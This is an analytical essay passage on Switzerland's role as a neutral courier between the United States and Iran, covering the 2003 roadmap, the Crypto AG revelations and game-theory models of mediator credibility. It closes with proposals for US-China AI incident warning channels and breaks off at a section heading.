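Another official, however, told the Financial Times that the administration did not question the proposal's authenticity, according to American Thinker (2008). The newspaper also reported that Washington had rebuked the Swiss foreign ministry for exceeding its mandate, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Iran's May 2003 Offer* (2006). Leverett recalled that the complaint came "literally a few days" after the fax. If the Americans believed that the proposal was Iranian, it is odd that they rebuked the Swiss for delivering it. They may have thought that Guldimann had written too much of it, or just not wanted to receive it.

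Iran never got a reply, so it could not tell whether Washington had rejected the roadmap, doubted it was genuine or never discussed it at a high level. Condoleezza Rice, who was national security adviser when the roadmap was sent, said in 2007 that she did not remember seeing it.

The doubts about Guldimann made the fax easier to ignore, but better proof of origin would probably not have changed the outcome. Leverett thought that the vice president, the defense secretary and in the end the president opposed this kind of diplomacy. When Frontline asked John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, whether the proposal was legitimate, he replied that Iran used talks to gain time for its nuclear programme. That objection would apply equally to a letter signed by Khamenei. Bush also cancelled a direct meeting with Iranian officials, planned for 21 May, after a bombing in Riyadh that some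 of his officials linked to al-Qaeda members in Iran.

### What would have settled its authority?

Only Khamenei's signature would have settled the matter. Kharrazi's would have shown that he supported the text, which few people doubted. Patrick Clawson, of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, told Frontline that Iran had once dismissed Kharrazi as a deputy foreign minister for unauthorised contacts with Americans, though Clawson thought that Iran had probably authorised them. Khamenei had publicly called negotiations with the United States useless a year earlier, so a signed offer could have embarrassed him if it leaked.

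Secret approaches are generally hard to authenticate, because any proof that would convince the recipient is also something the sender's opponents could use against him. Clawson recalled that the United States had been "badly burned" in the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, when it dealt with apparently official Iranians whom Tehran could disown.

The Americans could have asked Iran about the roadmap through another channel. Zarif met the American diplomat Zalmay Khalilzad in Geneva at about that time. Porter dates the meeting to 2 May, Rubin to the day before Guldimann delivered the paper, and Clawson to a week after the offer. Clawson thinks a serious Iranian proposal would have gone through Khalilzad. This is a fair objection, and Zarif did not bring up the roadmap in any of these accounts. But Khalilzad could also have asked about it if he had known about the fax. If Zarif had edited the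 text, his confirmation would have proved only that the foreign ministry was behind it.

Iranian intelligence officials would have been better to ask about the fax, because they did not work for Kharrazi's uncle. Armitage said the fax did not fit what these officials were saying, but he did not say that any American had asked them about it.

The roadmap also included a way to test whether Iran's leadership supported it. In the second step, both governments would publish matching statements at the same time. Neither Guldimann nor an ambassador in Paris acting alone could have produced an Iranian government statement. If someone who spoke for Khamenei had read out the agreed words, Washington would have had good evidence that the leadership stood behind the procedure, though not that it would accept every American aim. The United States would have had to publish a mild sentence about being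 ready for talks, and would have risked some embarrassment if Iran then stayed silent. That was a small risk to take for such evidence, but only if Washington wanted the talks.

Clawson and Nasr agree that the approach was deniable. Clawson thinks a serious offer would have come from someone the leader listened to, such as the head of the Revolutionary Guards' intelligence service, while Nasr thinks the fax was a first test that Iran might have followed with something more concrete if the Americans had answered. Armitage objected that Iran gave no sign of wanting better relations even after the United States sent aid for the Bam earthquake in December 2003. But by then Washington had ignored the roadmap and cancelled the May meeting, so Iran's silence in December is poor evidence of what it wanted in the spring.

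The affair did not end Guldimann's career. Rubin wrote in 2007 that Guldimann had "quietly left the foreign service", but he was on leave, teaching in Frankfurt, and later served as Swiss ambassador to Germany. Welti, who took over in Tehran in 2004, told Swissinfo that a message should contain nothing of the ambassador. He did not mention Guldimann, but he almost certainly remembered the fax.

### Crypto AG

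Switzerland's reputation for keeping secrets suffered in February 2020, a month after the Swiss had carried messages about the killing of Soleimani. Swiss and German public television and the Washington Post revealed that the CIA and its German counterpart, the BND, had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970. The BND withdrew in 1993, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

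Swissinfo reported that more than 100 countries, including Iran, bought the machines. Many customers trusted the company because Switzerland was neutral. Some of the machines had deliberately weak encryption. They seemed to work normally, but an intelligence service that knew the design and intercepted the signals could feasibly decrypt the messages.

According to Swissinfo, information from Crypto machines affected the course of the Iran hostage crisis that began in 1979. American intelligence may therefore have been reading Iranian messages with the help of a Swiss company while the Swiss ambassador was carrying American messages to Iran's leaders.

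The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the GPDel, investigated what the Swiss authorities had known. It interviewed 32 current and former federal officials and obtained an internal CIA history of the operation. The committee had no doubt that the history was authentic, although it contained mistakes about Switzerland. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) gives these main findings:

- Switzerland's foreign intelligence service learned in the autumn of 1993 that foreign services owned the company and that it was exporting weak machines.
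- The Swiss service collected technical details so that it could break the encryption itself. It later secured reliable access to this knowledge with American consent.
- Because the Swiss and American services acted by agreement, the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what the company did.
- The arrangement was legal, but successive defence ministers should have known about it. The service told none of them before 2019.

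Only the head of the foreign service and at most two colleagues knew the secret, according to Electrospaces' *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020). The director of the successor agency learned in 2017 how his staff could read messages encrypted by the weak machines, and refused to accept a note about what to do next. In May 2021 the Federal Council replied that the operation had "escaped political control", according to a report carried by the radio station 93.9 The Game.

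Before the inquiry, the Neue Zürcher Zeitung wrote that it would be "a disaster for Switzerland's neutral self-image" if the Federal Council had approved the spying and Swiss intelligence had benefited from it (quoted by Swissinfo). The committee confirmed that Swiss intelligence had benefited, but not that the Council had approved. This partly defends the ministers but is less reassuring to a foreign government, because Swiss diplomats may sincerely promise confidentiality without knowing what Swiss intelligence is doing. Swiss law still allows a foreign service to use a Swiss company to spy abroad if it works with the Swiss service to do so.

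The committee assumed that Crypto AG had never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect the equipment and influence its design. Another Swiss manufacturer, Omnisec, did sell them weak machines. Electrospaces, citing Swiss television, reports that the buyers included federal agencies and the intelligence services. The defence ministry discovered the problem between 2002 and 2008 and fixed it. Nobody has revealed whether the line to Tehran ever used such a machine.

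### Why Iran kept using the Swiss channel

Iran kept using the channel after the disclosures. Its ambassador in Bern told Swissinfo that Iran had informed the Americans through the Swiss embassy "well in advance" of its strike on Israel in April 2024. The ambassador may have exaggerated how early the warning came, since an early warning made the strike look more restrained. But an Iranian official who considered the Swiss channel discredited would probably not have boasted of using it.

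A weak cipher on the Swiss channel between the United States and Iran would give Washington little new information, because Washington already writes or receives every message. Interception by a third country, such as Israel or Russia, would do more harm, because that country could prepare for a strike or try to wreck a deal.

Crypto AG hurt Iran most through the machines Iran itself used. By reading messages between the Iranian foreign ministry and its embassies, the Americans could learn what Iran was willing to concede before it made an offer. Iran could protect itself against this by changing its equipment, without giving up the Swiss courier.

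The disclosures probably did not come as a complete surprise to Iran, which had arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for months on suspicion of spying. Swiss federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but could not establish who owned it. By 2020 Iran had used the Swiss channel for decades despite any suspicions it had.

Iran would still want to keep some things from the Americans. An Iranian minister may speak more openly to the Swiss ambassador than in the written reply, and the ambassador may report his impressions to Bern. If American intelligence could read those reports, it would learn more than Iran meant to tell Washington. But Iranian ministers already have reason to be careful, since Swiss ambassadors brief American officials in person.

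In the best-documented leaks, the information did not come from the Swiss. Zarif revealed the American note of January 2020 on television. Parsi got his copy of the 2003 roadmap from an Iranian official. Kessler wrote that his source for the cover letter thought State Department officials had mischaracterised it. A courier can stay silent, or threaten its staff with life imprisonment for leaking, as Pakistan did in 2026, but it cannot control what the two governments do with a message.

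If Switzerland refuses to discuss any message, it cannot easily deny an invented one. Al-Mayadeen, a broadcaster close to Hezbollah, claimed that Gabriel Lüchinger of the Swiss foreign ministry had brought Iran a message from the American envoy Steve Witkoff promising not to attack while talks were under way. An unnamed American official called the claim "false", according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran-Switzerland talks spark speculation over US message on nuclear negotiations*. An Iranian official who heard the rumour would have had to ask the Americans or the Swiss privately whether the promise was real.

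### Spying on the courier

Iran may also spy on the Swiss diplomats who carry the messages. In its annual assessment of July 2025, the Swiss Federal Intelligence Service listed Iran with Russia, China and North Korea among the states that had stepped up intelligence activity against Switzerland. According to The Jerusalem Post, the service warned that representing the United States in Tehran "increases the visibility of Swiss personnel to hostile services". It also saw a greater risk of "direct pressure" on Swiss staff abroad and called for tighter security at the Tehran embassy.

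The Swiss deliver American notes to Iran's foreign ministry, so Iranian spies would not need to steal them. They would learn more from the Swiss ambassador's reports to Bern, the names of Iranians who speak to him, and anything he knows about how serious an American threat is. The Revolutionary Guards might also want to know what Iran's foreign minister is telling the Americans. If the minister suspects they are listening, he may stick to his official text, and the ambassador would then have less to report about Iranian thinking.

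The intelligence warning appeared within hours of a Swiss television investigation into the unexplained deaths of several Swiss citizens in Iran. One of them, the Swiss embassy's first secretary, fell from a tower block in Tehran in May 2021. A man who identified himself as a former Guards officer alleged in the programme that someone had pushed her from her balcony after a surveillance operation went wrong. Iranian authorities had ruled the death a suicide.

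The warning is a government agency's published judgement about espionage in general, whereas the allegation comes from one man's account. Swiss investigators have not been able to check that account properly because Iran has refused to give Switzerland its complete files. Balthasar Glättli, a Green member of the Swiss parliament, called for an international investigation. Several opposition members planned to raise the deaths in the foreign affairs committee, but as of July 2025 parliament had not scheduled a formal inquiry.

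## Whether a neutral courier makes a message more believable

A government that receives a message from an enemy has to judge whether the enemy's leaders really sent it and whether it is true. A faithful courier helps to establish who sent it. When a Swiss ambassador delivers an American note, Iranian officials can be fairly sure that it comes from Washington, although the source is harder to confirm when nobody knows who approved a text, as with the roadmap of 2003. Knowing who sent a message helps much less in judging whether it is true. The State Department did send the message about "mutual respect" in April 1980, but American forces were preparing to raid Iran at the time.

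### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it neither burdens the sender nor directly affects the outcome. It matters only if it changes what the recipient believes and then does. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On*, contrasts it with costly signals, such as mobilising troops in a crisis. Mobilising raises the risk of war, so a government that does it shows some willingness to fight. Merely threatening to fight shows very little, because a bluffing government would make the same threat.

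Cheap talk works well when both sides want the same thing. Two people trying to meet, for example, have no reason to lie about where they will be. In a dispute, each side gains by seeming tougher than it is, so cheap talk works badly.

Many messages pass between enemies whose interests partly overlap. After a missile attack, both governments may want to avoid a wider war, but the attacker would also gain if its enemy relaxed too early. Iran's message in January 2020 that its retaliation was over therefore deserved some but not complete belief.

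### The missile that may have been an accident

Suppose a missile crosses a border and lands in an empty field. The government of the country it landed in thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the launch was an accident. The other side then sends a message saying that it was an accident.

How far this should change the government's mind depends on how often it would receive the same message if the launch had been deliberate. Say the sender would claim an accident 95 per cent of the time if that was true and 60 per cent of the time if it was false. In 1,000 such cases, 300 launches would be accidents and 700 would be deliberate. The recipient would get 285 true claims (95 per cent of 300) and 420 false ones (60 per cent of 700). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the share of claims that are true:

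0.95 × 0.30 / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.70) = 0.285 / 0.705 ≈ 0.40

The message has raised the government's estimate of the chance that it was an accident from 30 to about 40 per cent, which is probably not enough to make it call off retaliation.

Now suppose the courier checks the claim and passes it on only if the evidence supports it. All the true claims still get through, but the courier stops two out of three false ones, so after a deliberate launch a false claim arrives only 20 per cent of the time. The probability that a delivered claim is true becomes 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.285 / 0.425, or about 67 per cent.

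| Situation | Claim arrives if it was an accident | Claim arrives if it was deliberate | Belief in an accident afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers claim an accident as often as honest senders do | 95% | 95% | 30% |
| Courier only delivers | 95% | 60% | 40% |
| Courier checks and stops most false claims | 95% | 20% | 67% |
| Courier checks and stops nearly all of them | 95% | 5% | 89% |

The first row shows the worst case of cheap talk, in which every attacker sends the message and the figure stays at 30 per cent. The other rows assume that some attackers keep quiet, perhaps because they want their enemy to know that the attack was deliberate. The figure would also stay at 30 per cent if anybody could have written the text. In this example, proving who sent the message raises the figure by about ten percentage points, and checking the message raises it by another 27.

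To check the claim, the courier needs evidence that does not come from the sender, such as satellite images, intercepted communications or access to the launch crew and its records. A small embassy would struggle to obtain these. Even good evidence might show only where and when a missile was launched, not whether anyone had ordered the launch.

A neutral courier's checks make a message more believable only if both the recipient and the sender know about them. A sender who knows that the courier checks may send false claims by another route, so the recipient should be suspicious of a claim that an incident was an accident if it bypasses that courier.

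The recipient also learns from silence. If the checking courier delivers nothing and the recipient thinks the line is working, the recipient's belief that the event was an accident falls to about 3 per cent. But if the courier's embassy has closed without the recipient knowing, an innocent sender could look guilty.

A courier that withholds messages when they fail a check is no longer faithful in Welti's sense. It could instead deliver every message unchanged and add a separate note on what its own evidence shows. But it would then also be a witness, and the side it contradicted might end its mandate.

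### Why a mediator who takes sides can be easier to believe

Kydd argues that neutrality makes a mediator harder to believe when the message is a warning that the other side will fight, which is a common kind of message. Many diplomats, however, think that a mediator should be neutral.

After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell General Leopoldo Galtieri that Britain would fight. "Why are you telling me this?" Galtieri replied. "The British won't fight." In June 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks with Slobodan Milošević. The Russians warned Milošević to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's proposals.

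Haig sympathised with Britain, so he would have wanted Galtieri to believe the warning whether or not it was true. Russia, by contrast, sympathised with Serbia and had no reason to frighten it into unnecessary concessions. Kydd notes the counter-argument that Russia was no longer on Milošević's side and that the invasion threat mattered little. More than two months of bombing may also have persuaded Milošević without Moscow's help.

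In Kydd's model, one government holds a disputed prize and does not know whether its opponent is willing to fight for a larger share. A mediator has some information of its own about the opponent and reports to the holder. The holder then makes an offer, and the opponent accepts it or goes to war.

In Kydd's illustrative example, a mediator that wants peace has a reason to lie. The holder starts with even odds that the opponent is weak, meaning that the opponent would rather keep the status quo than fight. The mediator's information is right 60 per cent of the time. The holder offers the opponent half of the prize if it believes a report of weakness, and about 58 per cent if it believes a report of strength. When the mediator thinks the opponent is weak, the chance of war is 20 per cent if the mediator says so and about 3 per cent if it lies.

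If one side holds what is in dispute, a mediator who cares only about peace would always tell it that its opponent is strong. That side knows this, so it ignores the report even when it is true.

To be believed, the mediator must also care about the holder's share, so that it would be willing to say "you needn't concede" when it thought so. With Kydd's figures, if war would harm the mediator and the holder equally, the mediator must value the holder's share at least 78 per cent as much as the holder does, but no more than about 138 per cent as much. Above that limit, it would be so keen to avoid concessions that it would hide the opponent's strength.

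A mediator like this is hard to find. Kydd points out that Haig could judge British intentions because he had worked with British officials for years, but that the same connection made him useless to Argentina.

Switzerland's dependence on the United States may count against its diplomats in Tehran. But if Kydd is right, it might make them more believable in Washington when they warn that Iran will retaliate, because they have less reason to want American concessions. (Depending on the United States is not quite the same as sharing its preferences, so this should not be pushed too far.)

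### Vouching for an enemy

A state that claims an incident was an accident is asking the recipient to hold back and trust it not to take advantage. In *The Honest Broker*, Kydd (2005) models this problem and reaches a different conclusion about bias.

Each side in this model can cooperate or cheat. Both do well if both cooperate, and a side that cooperates while the other cheats does worst. A trustworthy side would rather cooperate than cheat, but it won't cooperate if it thinks the other side is likely to cheat. The mediator has some information about how each side behaved in the past, and privately tells each side whether it can trust the other.

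A mediator that deals with the two sides only once is believable only if it would rather see no deal than see either side cheated. A mediator that favours one side would vouch for that side regardless of the evidence, and one that only wants a deal would vouch for both. In the published version, Kydd (2006) requires the mediator to care about the issue, prefer a moderate outcome and not be too averse to conflict.

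The two models are compatible because they deal with different messages. A mediator's warning that the enemy will fight is more believable if the mediator favors the side it is warning. To reassure both sides about each other, a mediator must not want either of them to lose badly. In both cases, a mediator who would say anything to prevent a war has little credibility, and so can do little to prevent one.

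A mediator's concern for its reputation can make up for some bias or indifference. It has a reason to be honest if the parties will never use it again after it vouches for a side that cheats. Kydd suggests that this could work for the United Nations, or for the Scandinavian countries that specialise in resolving conflicts. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, add that democratic governments risk more by deceiving the parties, because their media are more likely to find out.

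Switzerland seems to fit both arguments, because it is a democracy and wants to be used as a courier again. But the Swiss in Tehran do not vouch for the messages they carry, and their secrecy makes it harder for journalists to catch a deception. If Lang had vouched for America's peaceful intentions before the raid of 1980, keeping Bani-Sadr's trust afterwards would have been much harder. Refusing to vouch probably helps the Swiss keep their mandate, but it also means their reputation does little to make a message more believable.

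### When a go-between adds nothing

Kydd assumes that the mediator already knows something about both sides. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute*, consider a mediator that has to learn everything from the two sides.

Suppose two countries are dividing a prize. The first demands a share, and the second accepts or fights. The first has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost it a tenth of the prize's value. Fighting would cost the second either a tenth or a half, with equal probability, and only the second knows which.

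The first country can demand 50 per cent, which its opponent will accept in either case, or 90 per cent, which its opponent will accept only if fighting would do it damage worth a half. The larger demand yields 60 per cent on average, so the first country makes it despite an even chance of war.

An honest conversation would prevent this war, but the second country has no reason to be honest. It gets 10 per cent of the prize if it admits that war would badly damage it, and 50 per cent if it claims that war would do it little damage. So it always makes the second claim, and the first country learns nothing from hearing it.

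Using a mediator between two countries changes nothing if the first country acts on the mediator's reports. The second country would lie to the mediator for the same reason it would lie to the first country directly. It would admit the truth only if the mediator's report could not affect the first country's demand, and then the report would be useless.

Fey and Ramsay prove that this holds much more generally. With or without a mediator, the same outcomes are possible, however many rounds of talks there are, whether they are public or private, and whatever the mediator wants. The proof requires that:

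- each side is uncertain only about what war would cost the other;
- the mediator has no information of its own and cannot check what it hears;
- the mediator cannot reward, punish or impose anything;
- either side can reject a settlement and fight.

Fey and Ramsay show that two sides can choose at random between proposals without a mediator, in a way that neither can predict or control. Each names a number between 0 and 1 at the same moment. They add the numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If one side picks its number at random, the other cannot influence the result. The two sides then use the result to choose a proposal as a mediator would have, and either can go to war if the other breaks the procedure.

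A mediator with its own information can do better than a courier. Fey and Ramsay give the example of Robert Gates, whom the United States sent to India and Pakistan during their 1990 crisis. He shared American intelligence and the results of war games, which indicated that neither side would gain from a war.

### A mediator who blurs what it hears

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) reaches a more hopeful result with a mediator who also starts with no information. In its model, the two sides are uncertain about each other's strength and therefore about who would win. The mediator asks each side in confidence whether it is strong or weak, then proposes a division without always revealing what the other side said.

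Suppose that each side is equally likely to be strong or weak and that war destroys 30 per cent of the prize. A strong side that fights a weak one takes everything that is left, and equals share it. With these numbers, the best strategy for the mediator is:

| What the two sides report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes equal shares |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70:30 for the strong side in 62.5 per cent of cases, and equal shares in the rest |
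| Both strong | Proposes equal shares in half of cases, and gives up in the other half, which leads to war |

A strong side that is offered half would fight if it knew its opponent was weak, because it would get 70 per cent. But it does not know, and there is a 57 per cent chance that the opponent is also strong, in which case fighting would get it only 35 per cent. Fighting is therefore worth 50 per cent on average, no more than the offer, so the strong side accepts.

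The risk that the mediator will give up deters weak sides from pretending to be strong. If a weak side bluffs and its opponent is strong, the talks may collapse and the weak side may lose everything. In this example, peace prevails 87.5 per cent of the time with the mediator, compared with 80 per cent when the two sides tell each other their strength directly.

This does not contradict Fey and Ramsay, because the uncertainty here is about my enemy's strength, not about what a war would cost him. Unlike his costs, his strength affects how well I would do in a war, so keeping me unsure about it can make me more cautious.

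The scheme's weakness is that the mediator must be prepared to walk away and let a war start. Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that mediation may otherwise be no better than direct talks. A Swiss or Qatari diplomat seems unlikely to give up on peace because both sides claimed to be strong.

In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tested a version of the model on people, with a computer mediator programmed to follow the best strategy. Participants were more honest with the computer than with each other, and in particular more willing to admit weakness, but peace was no more frequent. If even a few people lie about their strength, a strong player can do better by rejecting an offer of half, and the scheme starts to break down. Players' mistakes reduced their own payoffs only slightly but caused many more conflicts.

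### What the records of past disputes show

Statistical studies disagree about whether a mediator's bias helps. Kydd cites two that support his view that it can. Patrick Regan found that conflicts with neutral interventions lasted longer than those with biased ones. Christopher Gelpi studied crises from 1918 to 1988 and found that a state that challenged another did worse if it was allied to the mediator, as one would expect if mediators can persuade their friends to concede. But Kydd admits that many of Gelpi's mediators were great powers, which may have used rewards and threats on their allies. Beber (2012), however, argues in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* that biased mediators are relatively ineffective.

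Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions. Kydd calls a mediator unbiased if it does not care how the issue is settled, while another theorist, Robert Rauchhaus, calls a mediator neutral if it prefers a settlement between the two sides' proposals. Rauchhaus's neutral mediator could be believable even if Kydd's unbiased one is not.

Selection bias is a more serious problem. Governments often turn to a mediator after failing to settle a dispute themselves, so mediators get many of the hardest cases. Comparing disputes with and without mediators can therefore make mediation look harmful. Mediators also choose their disputes, and Beber argues that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to take it on. Biased and neutral mediators may therefore have different records because they accepted different cases.

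Fey and Ramsay tested their theory on 688 disputes between 1937 and 1984. They separated cases in which a third party acted as a go-between, before anyone had investigated the facts, from those in which it arbitrated or brought about negotiations. Only the second type of involvement had a statistically significant effect on whether the dispute ended. Good offices that encouraged the two sides to talk, for example by providing a meeting place, nearly tripled the odds that it would end.

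This is weaker support than it sounds, because the data cannot show whether go-betweens make a difference. The best estimate is that a go-between raised the odds of the dispute ending by about half, but the data are compatible with anything from a 40 per cent fall to a more than threefold rise.

Burcu Savun's 2008 study compared mediators by how much they knew. In her model, mediators with no independent information have a 1.4 per cent chance of success, and those with a lot of it have a 39.7 per cent chance. She measured information by embassies, trade and alliances. Trade and alliances also give a mediator influence, so some of this difference may come from pressure rather than knowledge.

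Experiments avoid the selection problem, because the researchers decide which disputes get a mediator. Jonathan Wilkenfeld and colleagues had 212 students at the University of Maryland play out a border crisis between Ecuador and Peru. Some had no mediator, some had one who could only relay messages and act as a sounding board, and some had one who could also offer rewards and punishments. Fey and Ramsay count the result as support for their theory, because only the more powerful mediators improved the settlements and shortened the crises. But students whose mediator could only relay messages also reached agreement more often than those with no mediator, which fits the theory less well.

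### How much of this applies to a pure courier?

A pure courier knows only what the sender tells it, adds nothing and has no rewards or threats to offer. Of the four models, only Fey and Ramsay's describes such a courier. Kydd's mediators have their own information and give advice, and the mediator in *Mediation and Peace* has to hide part of what it hears. A Swiss ambassador who hid part of an American note would break the rule that nothing of him should be in the message.

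Besides carrying messages, the Swiss brief American officials on Iranian politics. These briefings might make a message more believable in Washington by giving officials something to check it against. They would be most useful if they drew on what the ambassador had seen himself rather than what the Iranian foreign ministry wanted him to hear.

Fey and Ramsay compare a go-between with direct talks, so a courier could still be useful to governments that refuse to talk directly. They cite the United States and Iran, saying direct talks are "not physically possible" because neither has an embassy in the other's country. That is too strong, because American and Iranian officials have often met elsewhere. The obstacle is mainly political, and a courier can help by keeping the exchange private.

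### What privacy changes

Before the Oslo accords of 1993, Israel's government faced strong opposition at home to negotiating directly with the Palestinians. Fey and Ramsay note that Norway gave the two sides cover for secret talks, which it could do without knowing anything about either side's real intentions.

Privacy helps most with messages that would embarrass the sender. A government that admits firing a missile by mistake looks incompetent. Suppose the recipient initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a launch was an accident. Suppose also that a government would admit a real accident 95 per cent of the time in private but only half the time in public, while an attacker would falsely claim an accident 60 per cent of the time either way. A private claim would then raise the recipient's belief in an accident to about 40 per cent, while a public one would lower it to about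 26 per cent. But publicity may also deter liars, because journalists and other governments could expose them. If only 20 per cent of attackers lied in public, a public claim would raise the recipient's belief to about 52 per cent, more than a private one would.

Threats are usually more believable when made in public, because a leader who threatens an enemy openly and then does nothing may lose support at home. Abandoning the same threat in a private note does little political damage, which makes the note less frightening but gives the sender more room to back down.

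A private request also lets the recipient save face, because a leader can present a concession as his own decision instead of looking weak by giving way to a public demand. The courier's neutrality matters here mainly because receiving its ambassador is routine and commits neither side to anything.

Deniability makes it safer to make an offer, as with the roadmap of 2003, but the recipient may reasonably take a deniable offer less seriously than one the sender would have to defend. The sender also cannot count on the message staying private, as Zarif's disclosure of the American note in January 2020 showed. A careful government has to write even a secret message knowing that its own public may hear of it.

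## Whether a neutral state could carry AI warnings

The United States and China make the world's most powerful AI models, and each has an embassy in the other's capital. They therefore don't need a protecting power. A neutral state that carried AI warnings between Washington and Beijing would need a special agreement with both. (An AI warning is a notice from one government to another that an AI system has caused, or may cause, serious harm across borders.)

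The agreement would have to cover immunity. The Vienna Convention protects an embassy's official correspondence, which it defines as correspondence relating to the embassy and its functions. Delivering American warnings is not a normal function of a Swiss embassy in Beijing, so China would need to confirm in writing that it would treat the warnings as protected.

### The channel agreed in September 2026

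The American and Chinese governments have already agreed to warn each other directly. On 20 September 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The proposal left out American controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

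Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on the channel later that week in Washington. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The next day the Chinese State Council confirmed a channel for "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) mentions the channel in one sentence, without further detail. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications.

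The difference between "SI" (super intelligence) and "AI" may reflect only Trump's choice of words. But if American officials take "super intelligence" to mean the most advanced models and Chinese officials take "AI" to mean any model, they will disagree about which incidents to report.

By 17 November, the U.S. and Chinese governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical event for an attack. Bessent, who said in a November speech that the AI dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", gave no start date for the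 channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Ng (2026) wrote in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. The United States had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting, which analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted among the strains on a fragile détente. It is unclear whether the channel was working in early December.

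Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that such a system requires the two sides only to accept that both are vulnerable, not to trust each other first. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, also thought the system was easily achievable but doubted that governments would use it well. He pointed out that it did not include private companies. This is a serious gap, since a company will usually be the first to know that its own model has gone wrong.

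### Proposals for a two-sided channel

After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh. They provisionally recommend starting with a strictly bilateral channel, because the United States and China lead in AI and each additional party would bring its own agenda and require more coordination. Other countries might join later.

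Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. Their channel would carry technical facts about such incidents. It would be voluntary, and officials would use it routinely between emergencies to keep it working. Other channels would handle clearly hostile acts by a state and arguments about who was to blame.

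Elmgren and Koh also considered who should answer at each end. The State Department could run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI developers. The Chinese foreign ministry could run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI. Because the foreign ministry lacks technical expertise, the Cyberspace Administration might take the lead instead. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are especially likely to stop when relations worsen.

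Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose something broader, also for IAPS. Their standing dialogue would have four functions:

- developing shared definitions of AI risks and incidents;
- exchanging routine information about risks, incidents and domestic rules;
- setting up procedures for notification;
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

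It would have a coordinating group and subgroups that include technical officials and industry representatives, which would partly meet Harjani's objection. The model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren argue that such talks last when they are regular and narrow and both sides find them useful. The precedent is less reassuring in a crisis, because China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

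MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) make a more modest proposal in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They want technical experts to compare ways of testing models and reducing risks, without bargaining, and perhaps to promise to call each other when something urgent happens. They blame the poor result of the American–Chinese AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 on Washington sending technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. A warning could fail the same way if its recipient cannot tell a routine intrusion from a dangerous one.

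### CATALINK

Switzerland already helps to pay for CATALINK, a design for a system to send secure messages between the leaders of nuclear-armed states in a crisis, but it would not carry the messages itself. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit organisation, developed the design after meetings at Stanford University in 2019. The Swiss and German foreign ministries have promised support through 2027, according to IST's *Announcing Continued Support from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs* (2025).

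Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK* explains how a message would travel:

1. Representatives of two governments meet in person beforehand and exchange encryption keys.
2. A leader writes a text message on a simple device called the Puck and chooses one or more recipients.
3. A second component, the Broker, selects a route.
4. The message goes over whichever network is available. The last resort is a permanent mesh network that uses several radio frequencies.
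5. Only the chosen recipients can decrypt it.

Each government would build its own devices from a published design, with parts from suppliers it trusts. No government would then have to trust a foreign manufacturer, as Crypto AG's customers had to. The messages should arrive within minutes.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) designed CATALINK for nuclear crises, although *The CATALINK Brief* also mentions "other high-stakes events like disaster response". An AI warning could fit that description, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. But a device that connects presidents is a poor way to reach the engineers who have to block an attack, and IST thinks the system needs support from most or all nuclear-armed states to work. So far, CATALINK exists only as designs and prototypes.

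### Where a neutral could still help
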